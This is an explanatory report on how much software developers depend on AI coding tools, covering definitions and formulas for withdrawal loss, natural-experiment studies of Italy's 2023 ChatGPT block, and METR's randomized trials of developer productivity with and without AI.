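# How much software developers depend on AI coding tools, and what it costs to work without them

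## What does it mean to depend on an AI coding tool?

An AI coding tool is any product that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write, change or explain computer code. Developers began widely using these tools, which could then finish a line or a function, in 2022. By 2026, the most capable ones could take a written description of a task and return a tested change for a colleague to review. Developers can lose access when a provider's servers go down, a monthly allowance runs out, an employer caps spending, or a government blocks a service.

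In the strict sense, a developer or team depends on AI if they would do worse after losing access than if they had never adopted it. In everyday speech, people say they depend on anything they use all day. A developer who does every task with AI may slow down a great deal without it, yet still match the pace of a colleague who never used it. Only a developer who falls below that colleague's pace is dependent in the strict sense. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of what developers produce, which parts of the work the tools have taken over, and what "without AI" refers to.

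### From task to release

Most software teams keep their code in a version-control system, a program that records each change and lets developers undo it. The usual one is Git, and GitHub is a widely used site for sharing Git projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the typical course of the work. It starts with an issue, a written note of a fault to fix or a feature to add. A developer takes the issue, opens a branch (a separate line of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect others' work) and writes the change, saving it along the way in commits, each with a short description. When the branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes the change to colleagues. They review it, ask for corrections and merge it into the main code. Periodically, the project packages the merged changes as a release, a numbered version that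 people can install.

GitHub records the date of each of these steps, which is why so much research counts them, but the counts measure different things. The number of commits depends heavily on habit. One developer may commit every few minutes and another once a day for the same work, and an agent that commits on its own changes the count again. A pull request is closer to a finished unit of work, but it can contain anything from a spelling correction to a new payment system, and reviewers reject some. Releases are closest to what users receive, but they are too rare to reveal much about a disruption lasting one afternoon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which tracks public software activity since coding agents arrived, cautions that GitHub's totals include inactive accounts and projects, and that a rise in activity does not establish how much more usable software exists. Gains in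 coding also shrink before they reach a release, so a fall in commits may overstate the fall in software. The share of a gain or loss in coding that reaches finished software is called the pass-through.

### Three generations of tools

The first AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines or a whole function while the developer types. The developer then accepts, adapts and runs the result. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates one early product, Deep TabNine, to July 2019. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first that developers adopted widely. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT followed in November 2022. They write snippets and explain errors, but the developer has to copy code between the chat window and the editor. In 2023, a few programs such as AutoGPT could write files and try again after errors, but their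 models were too weak to sustain this.

A coding agent plans and carries out a multi-step change, running commands and tests. It consists of a language model and a harness, the term *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) uses for the software around the model that governs how it behaves. With interactive coding agents, which spread from early 2025, the developer describes a task, then watches and approves as the agent reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. Cursor works this way inside the editor, and Claude Code from a command line.

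Autonomous coding agents work with little or no supervision until the task is done. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests, puts its commits in a draft pull request and notifies the developer. The two kinds of agent are no longer clearly distinct, as Demirer and colleagues point out, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

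When developers lose an AI coding tool, the work they have to take over depends on the tool's generation. A developer who loses autocomplete types the same code in the same editor, more slowly. One who loses an interactive agent has to edit across files and run tests without it. One who loses autonomous agents has to work out where each agent had got to, then do everything up to the pull request, perhaps on several tasks at once.

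How large a task an agent can take on depends mostly on its model. In December 2026 the frontier models, the most capable available, are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Fable first and Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Companies sell access by subscription or by token. A subscription buys an allowance of use for a fixed fee; in April 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported ChatGPT plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. Billing by token charges for each small unit of text the model reads or writes. Fable and Astra both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a task that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12 before any discount for repeated text. GitHub Copilot has combined the two methods since 1 June 2026. Its subscriptions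 include a monthly stock of credits that are spent by the token, and users on paid plans can buy more. According to The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026*, the $10 plan comes with $10 of credits, which wouldn't cover that $12 task, but autocomplete uses no credits. A Copilot user who runs out and buys no more can therefore still use autocomplete, which is a generation or two older.

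### The gain, the fall and the gap below the start

A hypothetical developer who would produce 100 units of work a month had they never adopted AI produces 140 with it and 85 just after losing it. Adopting AI adds 40 units, and losing it removes 55. The developer's dependence is the 15-unit difference between what they produce just after losing AI and what they would have produced had they never adopted it.

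The baseline for measuring dependence is what the same developer would produce today after the same years of work without AI, not what they produced before adopting it. Nobody can observe that baseline directly. Suppose a developer produced 100 units before adopting AI and, two years later, produces 85 without it. If two years of work without AI would have raised their output to 110, dependence is 25 units, and a comparison with old records would miss 10 of them.

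Most research reports uplift, which is output with AI divided by output without it, so that 2x means twice as much. The withdrawal loss is the share of current output that disappears when access ends. If the developer falls back exactly to the never-adopted level, one follows from the other:

withdrawal loss = 1 − 1/U

where U is the uplift. The percentages look odd at first because they have different bases. An uplift of 2x is a gain of 100%, measured against the old output, and losing it costs 50%, measured against the new.

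Dependence makes the loss larger. Let D be the shortfall below the never-adopted level, as a share of that level (0.15 in the example). Output after withdrawal is then 1 − D times the never-adopted output, and current output is U times the never-adopted output, which gives

withdrawal loss = 1 − (1 − D)/U

For the invented developer that is 1 − 0.85/1.4, or 39%, which matches 55 units out of 140.

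| Uplift | Loss with no dependence | Loss with 15% dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | 21% | 33% |
| 1.4x | 29% | 39% |
| 1.8x | 44% | 53% |
| 2x | 50% | 57.5% |
| 5x | 80% | 83% |

If AI tools raise productivity only a little, dependence accounts for much of the output lost when the tools are taken away. At 5x productivity, dependence adds three percentage points to an already very large loss. So a team with very productive tools can suffer a severe loss without them and yet have almost no dependence. The team can prepare for losing access by arranging a backup supplier, and reduce dependence by practicing without AI.

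The loss implied by a reported uplift depends on what the study meant by "without AI." A researcher who compares new adopters with people who never adopted sets 140 against 100 and gets an uplift of 1.4x. A researcher who bars habitual users from AI on some tasks sets 140 against 85 and gets about 1.65x. The simple formula converts 1.65x into the true loss of 39%, which includes dependence, but converts 1.4x into 29%, ten points too low. Determining whether the developer is dependent requires all three outputs, not just one of the uplifts.

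### Faster work and more valuable work

The invented units also obscure the fact that people do different work once AI makes some tasks quicker. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time AI saves on the tasks a person would have done before AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time it saves on the tasks the person does now. Uplift in value compares how much the person's work is worth before and after AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do.

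METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests. In the more extreme of its two examples, a document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. METR assumes that the value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each kind of work. That produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

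The engineer's old task list took 8 hours by hand and would now take 4.8 with the tool, an uplift of 1.67x. The new list takes 8 hours with the tool and would have taken 24 by hand, an uplift of 3x. The value of the engineer's work rises by a factor of 2.24. These three figures describe the same engineer on the same day, but they imply different losses if the tool is withdrawn: 40%, 67% and 55%, respectively.

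Value falls between the two measures of speed when people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. Many do not, and METR notes that the order can then reverse. METR also warns about "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An agent may save forty hours on a dashboard, but the saving adds almost no value if nobody would have spent forty hours on it. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group, treats its own estimates of the time AI saves on OpenAI's public Codex code as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. For its survey of AI users, published the same month, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, and defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

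### The first hour, the first month and the first year

The two lists of tasks also help explain why the loss changes with time. In METR's example, the tool stops at ten in the morning, when the engineer has planned four documents and four pull requests. That work would take 24 hours by hand. An engineer who sticks to the plan finishes a third of it by evening, a loss of 67%. One who replans the day with fewer pull requests loses 55% of the value.

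The short-run figure is also lower because much of a developer's work can wait an hour. If the developer reviews colleagues' changes or reads documentation during the outage and restarts the agents afterwards, output falls sharply in that hour but barely changes over the week. An hour's outage can set the developer back by far more than an hour if it interrupts a long job that the agent must start over, or if it falls on the day of a release.

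Over a month without their AI coding tool, developers have less work they can postpone, and the effect of losing the tool becomes harder to hide. They also start to adjust. Some switch to another provider or connect the same harness to a different model, and those who have to write code by hand get faster at it. But they run into code that an agent wrote and no person has read closely, which is slow to change by hand.

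In a year, a firm can hire people, drop products or retrain its staff. The developer whose output fell to 85 may climb back to 100, which ends the dependence but leaves a withdrawal loss of 29%. Or output may stay at 85 because the firm had organised its whole operation around agents, with fewer people and more software to maintain. There is no general reason for the loss to shrink steadily, so a yearly estimate scaled up from a two-hour outage may be too high or too low.

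### Opportunity cost

Withdrawal loss counts units of work but reflects little of their value. Opportunity cost is the value of the work a developer gives up, by choice or necessity, to do something else. Suppose a fix would take half an hour with an agent and four hours by hand. The opportunity cost of doing it by hand is the value of the best work the developer would otherwise have done in the extra three and a half hours. Although the fix takes eight times as long, that cost is small if the developer would have tidied up old code, but it may exceed their salary for the month if they would have repaired a broken payment system.

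A firm's opportunity cost of working without AI includes more than the costs to its individual developers. It also includes sales lost because a feature is late, and the time designers and testers spend waiting for code. Firms can reduce these losses in ways an individual cannot, by moving the remaining AI budget to the most urgent project or by hiring. Using AI also has an opportunity cost, since the money spent on tokens and the hours developers spend reviewing agents' output could go to something else. One way to estimate these costs is to ask for a person's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up something they have.

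### Finding out what would have happened

Every quantity above compares what happened with something that did not happen. In randomized trials, researchers randomly assign which people work with AI, or which tasks a person does with it, so differences between the groups come from AI or from luck. When researchers can't randomize, they look for natural experiments, events such as a government ban or an outage that cut off some people but not others. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to sort the evidence on AI and productivity.

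The standard method for a natural experiment is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose a country blocks an AI coding tool in a week with a public holiday, and its developers go from 50 pull requests a week to 40. In a neighbouring country with the same holiday and no block, developers go from 50 to 47. Subtracting the 3 lost to the holiday from the total drop of 10 leaves 7 that can be attributed to the block. A before-and-after comparison of the first country alone would attribute all 10 to the block.

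The comparison assumes that, without the block, the two groups would have changed in the same way. Researchers cannot verify this, but they can check whether the groups did so before the block, and they can choose the unaffected group carefully. Demirer and colleagues pair each developer who adopts a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, rather than with apparent non-adopters at the time, many of whom may be using AI privately.

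A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. For example, developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, when their output would have risen anyway. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues also require the paired developer to have been about as active as the adopter on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it.

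Selection can also bias a randomized trial before tasks are randomly assigned. In a February 2026 update on its own trials, METR (2026) described a growing selection problem in who took part and which tasks they brought. It attributed this mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI and partly to lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study). Some participants also told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks, ones that suited agents. If the developers who expect to suffer most without AI stay away, the trial is left with those who need it least and underestimates the loss from working without it.

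Dependence is harder to measure than withdrawal loss. Researchers can measure the drop from 140 to 85 during a ban or an outage if they have a good comparison group that kept its access. The 100 has to come from developers who never adopted AI, and they probably differ from the rest. Some work on code that the tools handle badly, some work at firms that forbid the tools, and some dislike using them.

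## What happened to programmers' output when Italy blocked ChatGPT?

Developers in Italy lost ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 and got it back four weeks later, while developers in neighbouring countries kept it. Researchers have used the episode as a natural experiment in three papers. Their estimates of the effect on output are a 50% fall over two working days, a 6.4% fall over four weeks, and no overall fall.

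### How Italy lost access

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). OpenAI itself cut off access on 1 April, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there (The Decoder, 2023). According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, people who connected from an Italian internet address then saw a notice that OpenAI had disabled the service. Because the block worked by address, they could get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country.

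On 12 April, Italy's privacy authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions, which included a clear privacy notice, a way for people to correct or erase false data about themselves, and an age check (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). OpenAI had agreed to give users more transparency and more rights (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023).

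The block took effect on a Saturday, so the first working week without ChatGPT began on Monday 3 April. That was the week before Easter Sunday, 9 April. Many people take time off that week, more in some countries than in others.

### Why a sudden loss is easier to interpret

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for studying the loss of a tool rather than its adoption. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, which can create a selection effect. They also adopt it at different times, so an average over adopters mixes people who have used it for a week with people who have used it for months. In Italy, OpenAI cut off the whole country on one day, for reasons unrelated to any developer's work.

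A sudden block shows how much output programmers lose when a tool is taken away, including any loss caused by dependence on it. It doesn't show how much they gained by adopting the tool. In Italy, dependence probably added little to the loss, because ChatGPT was only four months old.

The weak point is that only one country lost access. Anything else that affected Italian developers that April, such as a holiday they took differently from developers elsewhere, would look like an effect of the block in the data. Adding more Italian developers doesn't help, because the same events would have affected them too.

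### The first two days

Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* on 20 April 2023, while the block was still in force. They used time-stamped records of the public GitHub activity of 8,193 developers, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Their preferred measure of output was releases. Few developers publish a release on any given day, so they recorded only whether each developer had done so. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block, 27 and 28 March, with the Monday and Tuesday after it began, 3 and 4 April.

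Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France, about half the usual 2.4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a 50% fall in output, but their broader measures of activity, including one that counted code uploads and pull requests, showed no detectable change. Developers who listed no organisation showed no detectable change on any measure.

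The 50% fall is also based on very few releases. About 960 of the Italian developers listed an organisation, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points over two days means about 23 fewer cases of one of them publishing a release on a given day. The margin of error for the fall runs from roughly 10% to 90% of the usual rate.

By 5 April the difference had gone, and it didn't return on 6 or 11 April. Releases didn't rise above normal afterwards, as they should have if developers had only postponed them by a couple of days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost the time looking for a way round the block. Comparing Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries, they found that Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on 3 April, then subsided over the next three days. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9%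 over the week. The timing fits their explanation, but the figures cover the whole Italian population, and nobody knows whether the developers who missed a release were the ones setting up VPNs.

As a check, the researchers looked at actions that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as editing a project's wiki or adding a member to it, and found no effect. They also report that the fall came mainly from older accounts and from developers with 15 followers or fewer. Their estimates don't support the distinction by followers, because the fall was 1.1 points both for developers with few followers and for those with many, and only the margin of error differed.

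### The first week

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used 36,358 developers and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared Monday to Thursday before the block with Monday to Thursday after it, leaving out Good Friday. Their main measure became whether a developer was productive on a given day, meaning they made a commit, closed an issue or pull request, or published a release.

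Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change overall. The chance of a productive day was 23%, and they estimated a rise of 0.6 percentage points for Italy, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 2.1. However, developers closed fewer issues, a routine task. The decline was concentrated among experienced developers, defined as those with accounts opened before 2017. Their daily chance of closing an issue fell by 0.8 points from a base of 2%.

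Developers with newer accounts did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of a productive day rose by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 8% to 9%. The increase peaked two days into the working week and then shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of pull requests, which Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret as a sign of higher quality. They suggest that ChatGPT misled people who couldn't spot its mistakes. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

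Several of their own checks weaken the finding about newer accounts:

- The measure of quality is hard to tell apart from quantity. It averages only 2.6% among newer accounts, so a day with no closed pull request must count as zero. Whether a developer had any pull request merged that day rose by exactly the same amount, 1.18 points.
- Kreitmeir and Raschky ran their method on the week before the block, when nothing should have happened. The acceptance measure fell among newer Italian accounts by 0.6 points relative to the other countries. That was the "before" week in the main comparison, so about half of the later rise may be a return to normal.
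- They also ran it on the week before Easter 2022. The chance of a productive day among newer accounts rose by 1.6 points, close to the 1.9 points of 2023 on the same measure. The 2022 sample was much smaller and the estimate is not significant, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary Easter pattern.
- They tested ten outcomes in four groups of developers. Of 40 comparisons, about four should pass a 10% significance threshold by luck alone. Eleven passed, and after they corrected for the number of tests, four did.

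The fall in closed issues among experienced developers is somewhat more robust. The main model lets Italy and the other countries follow different straight-line trends over the eight days, which is a short period for estimating them. Without those trends, the fall among experienced developers shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.4 but remains significant, while the fall in the average over all developers disappears. When Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people from different countries working on the same project, experienced Italians were also about a fifth less likely than usual to produce something on a given day. This suggests that the block reduced experienced developers' output, an effect hidden by the overall average.

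### Four weeks without ChatGPT and four weeks after

Bonabi and colleagues thought a few days was too short a period to study, since software work goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. To make the groups comparable, they matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles, activity and programming languages. They also adjusted for the number of working days in each country each week.

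Code output, the sum of new projects, commits and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the block, with a margin of error running from about 2% to 10%. Commits make up nine tenths of that total, so it is close to a count of commits. Output returned to its earlier level when ChatGPT came back.

Relative to the last week before the block, output was 8% lower in the first week, 3% lower in the second, 1% lower in the third and 7% lower in the fourth. Only the first and fourth weeks' drops are statistically significant. Developers finding workarounds could explain why the loss shrank over the first three weeks, but not why it grew again in the fourth. That week included a public holiday on Tuesday 25 April in Italy and Portugal, but not in France. The adjustment for working days accounts for the Tuesday, but not for any Italians who also took the Monday off.

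Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference between Italy and the comparison group in any week before the block, which supports the assumption that the groups were moving together. But relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6% higher in the two earliest weeks than just before the block. Using the average of all eight earlier weeks as the baseline reproduces the 6.4% fall, while using only the last four gives about 4%. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect a decline that had begun in February.

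Output fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, while the changes for everyone else were too small to distinguish from zero. In the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, novices' output was still 8.5% below its earlier level, though that estimate only just passes the loosest threshold for statistical significance. Bonabi and colleagues read this as heavy reliance on the tool. But ChatGPT was available again by then, so its absence can't explain the remaining shortfall, which could come from projects that novices abandoned in April or from something unrelated to the ban that was affecting new Italian accounts. The data also can't show dependence in the strict sense, because they include no comparison group of novices who had never used ChatGPT.

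Bonabi and colleagues also found that, during the block, developers took up new programming languages (ones they hadn't used in any earlier project) 8.4% less often, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The drop was concentrated among developers with accounts of middling age, for whom it was 15.2%, and in languages that are hard to learn or poorly documented. Using a new language is a sign of learning, but it doesn't measure how well someone can program unaided. Later tests of skill after AI use examine that directly.

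They also measured knowledge sharing by reviews of other people's pull requests, new issues and discussions. It didn't change significantly during the block, but rose to 9.6% above its earlier level once ChatGPT was back. They suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved to help colleagues. But developers also had ChatGPT before the block, so its return should only have restored the old level. The increase was significant in only one week, the third after the return, and could be due to chance or some unrelated event in Italy. The abstract's claim that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing by 9.6% is stronger than this evidence supports.

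### Why the answers differ

| Study | Comparison countries | Days or weeks without ChatGPT | Main measure | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Any release that day | About 50% fall, only among developers listing an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | Any productive action that day | No significant change |
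| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Weekly count of projects, commits and pull requests | 6.4% fall |

Much of the difference between 50% and zero comes from how output was measured. A release is the last step of a long process, so a developer who delays one until the next day counts as having produced nothing that day. The 2024 measure has the opposite weakness, because a developer who slows from ten commits to two still counts as productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the release measure, so the 50% is not a sound estimate of the share of programming work that Italy lost.

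The difference in time periods explains less of the gap between the two studies' results than Bonabi and colleagues suggest. When they restricted their data to the first week of the block, output fell by 8.7%, more than over the whole period. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 analysis covers four working days of that week and finds no fall. The yes-or-no measure doesn't account for all of the gap either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also found no overall fall when they used counts. Nor is the gap probably due to Spain, where many people take time off in the week before Easter, which could make Italy's output look better by comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each comparison country in turn.

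The two analyses also differ in how much weight they give prolific developers, which could matter a good deal. Bonabi and colleagues used a Poisson regression, which gives the most weight to developers who produce a lot. The daily records in the 2024 analysis are mostly zeros, and it uses logarithms of the counts, which give prolific developers much less influence. If the block mainly slowed down the most prolific developers, both results could be right, but neither paper tests this.

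The two studies conflict on inexperienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the newer half of accounts gained from the block, while Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter lost 15.2%. The different cut-offs don't easily explain the conflict, because Bonabi and colleagues found no gain among the next-newest accounts either. Account age is also a crude measure of experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub last year. The loss among novices is better supported, given the doubts about the gain reported in 2024, but four weeks in one country aren't enough to settle the question.

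The researchers also disagree about the alternatives developers had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, so neither would have been ordinarily available there in April 2023. These dates make their account more convincing. Both teams say that GitHub Copilot kept working. To see whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They call the two results similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if some developers had switched.

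Workarounds make all the estimates too small. A developer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN counts as blocked but lost only the time it took to set up the VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on company machines, so the workaround was probably most common on private computers. Bonabi and colleagues found a larger fall in the first week, before many people could have arranged a VPN, which is consistent with workarounds hiding some of the effect.

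### Averaging over people who never used ChatGPT

None of the researchers could see who used ChatGPT. Their figures are averages over every active developer in Italy, including those who had never opened it and so lost nothing when it went. If non-users' output didn't change, then

average loss = s × e

where s is the share of output that came from ChatGPT users before the block and e is the loss among those users. Dividing the measured average by a guess at s gives the loss per user. If 30% were users, and they were about as productive as everyone else, a 6.4% average implies a loss of about 21% for each of them.

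| Share who were ChatGPT users | Loss per user, all developers (6.4% average) | Loss per user, novices (15.2% average) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 43% | More than 100%, impossible |
| 30% | 21% | 51% |
| 60% | 11% | 25% |
| 100% | 6.4% | 15% |

The 30% share of users is illustrative, and the estimated loss per user depends heavily on it. Dividing the average loss by that share also widens the uncertainty, so a range of 2% to 10% becomes 7% to 35% per user. If a quarter of the users had got round the block, the central estimate of the loss per user would rise from 21% to 28%.

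The table also implies that more than 15% of novices used ChatGPT, since otherwise the measured loss would exceed everything the users produced. If 30% had used it, each novice user would have lost half their output, which means ChatGPT had been doubling it. That is hard to believe of an early chatbot whose code developers had to copy into their editors by hand, so either most novices used it or the measured loss of 15.2% is too high. For developers as a whole, if they had not become dependent on ChatGPT, a 21% loss implies that it had raised their output 1.27x, which is easier to believe.

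Because the sample included developers who didn't use ChatGPT, the finding of no overall effect doesn't rule out a fall among those who did. The margin of error in the 2024 analysis extends to a fall of about 4% in the chance of a productive day. If 30% of the developers were users, their chance could have fallen by as much as 13%.

### From a 2023 chatbot to a 2026 coding agent

The Italian block took away one chat assistant. Developers kept their editors, their habits and, if they paid for it, GitHub Copilot, and until a few months earlier they had written most of their code without AI. Coding agents do far more of the work than ChatGPT did then, so the 21% in the illustration is a poor guide to how much a heavy user of agents would lose in 2026.

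The national loss would have been larger if more programmers had used the same tool. If each user loses 21%, the average loss is 6.4% when users produce 30% of the output and 19% when they produce 90%. Applying the Italian 6.4% to a firm where nearly every developer uses agents implicitly assumes that most of them don't.

The block was also unusually easy to wait out or get around. From 12 April developers knew what conditions OpenAI had to meet for ChatGPT to return, and by what date, so they could put off the work they most wanted it for. They could also reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which doesn't help when the provider's own servers fail, as in the outages of 2026. In an outage like those, developers can switch to a rival's model, but Italian developers had few rival models to switch to.

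All three papers rely on public GitHub records, which leave out most of the code that companies write for themselves. A volunteer on an open-source project can stop for a month with little consequence, but a developer with a deadline has to continue by hand or find another tool. Commit counts would also be harder to interpret if these studies were repeated in 2026. In April 2023 people made nearly all the commits, so fewer commits usually meant that people had done less. Coding agents now make commits themselves, often many small ones, and a block would remove those at once even if developers finished the same work by hand in a few large commits.

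## What do experiments find when developers work without AI or with an older model?

Researchers who studied the Italian block could not see which developers had used ChatGPT, but in a randomized trial they know who was allowed to use AI. However, a trial needs some developers to agree to work without AI, and more have declined as the tools have improved.

### The autocomplete trials

The earliest trials tested autocomplete and are now dated. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a basic web server in JavaScript than those without it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those using an autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks.

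The share of time that AI saves on a task equals the share of output a developer loses without it. If a task takes 10 hours by hand and 8.2 with AI, AI saves 18% of the time. In a 41-hour week, a developer finishes five such tasks with AI and 4.1 without it, which is 18% less output. Peng's result therefore implies a loss of about 56% on the one task studied. Cui and colleagues measured output and found that AI multiplied it by 1.26, which implies a loss of 21%. Neither figure can include much effect from dependence, since the tools were new.

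Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) explained in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* why such results may not carry over to ordinary work. The web server task is small and self-contained, has tests the programmer can see, and probably resembles a lot of the code the model learned from. Field experiments use real work, but they count outputs like pull requests, and a developer with AI may just split the same work into more of them.

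### METR's first trial

Becker and colleagues at METR tried to avoid both problems. They let developers choose real tasks from their own projects and had them define each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed on it. Between February and June 2025, they paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks of about two hours each. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

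For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model, but could still use search engines. They recorded their screens, submitted each change to the project, answered the reviewers' comments and reported their hours. In 54 recordings, the researchers found three cases of cheating.

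Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The outside experts METR consulted also expected AI to save time, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

Taken at face value, the result means that these developers would have gained from losing AI, finishing 19% more work in the same hours. They were also free to leave the tools alone on any task, so permission to use AI should not have slowed anyone who judged correctly when it would help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

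- The developers expected too much of AI.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for it to add.
- AI coped badly with large, complicated bodies of code.
- Its suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.
- It did not know the unwritten conventions of the projects.

The sample is too small to establish any one of these, and the researchers call this part of their work speculative. Some developers also told them that working with AI took less effort. That could explain why the work felt faster, but the researchers found the evidence on this unclear.

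The trial's result also depended on what the researchers measured. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, so a study that measured lines of code would have shown a large gain for the same people on the same tasks.

The study had only sixteen developers, and at the lower end of its margin of error the slowdown nearly vanishes. A forum post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, reanalysed the data and put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. It estimates that if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the study could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. Becker and colleagues also expected that developers working on new projects or in unfamiliar code might gain a lot from the same tools.

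The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% result is weak evidence of how losing AI would affect developers in late 2026. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is a more durable finding. It is a reason for caution about every figure based on developers' own estimates of their speedup, including the median of 3x in METR's May 2026 survey.

### The second trial

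METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025, after coding agents had spread. As in the first trial, developers worked on their own tasks, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Ten developers returned and 47 joined, supplying more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The new recruits worked on a wider range of software, including small and recent projects. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

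| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

For returning developers, the central estimate has changed from a 19% slowdown with AI to an 18% time saving. This implies that they would lose 18% of their output without AI, but the range runs from a 38% loss to a 9% gain. For developers new to the study, the estimated loss is 4%, with a range from a 15% loss to a 9% gain, so neither estimate rules out no effect.

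The new recruits had a smaller estimated gain from AI than the returning developers. This is unexpected, because some recruits worked on small, young projects, and the first trial suggested that AI helps least in large, old ones. With so few returning developers, the difference may be chance, but it could also come from who agreed to take part and what they brought.

### Refusals, withheld tasks and unreliable clocks

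In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR itself called these data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI, even on tasks of their own choosing and for pay. One developer whom METR invited back from the first trial was "torn" between helping to update the evidence and the fact that "I also really like using AI!"

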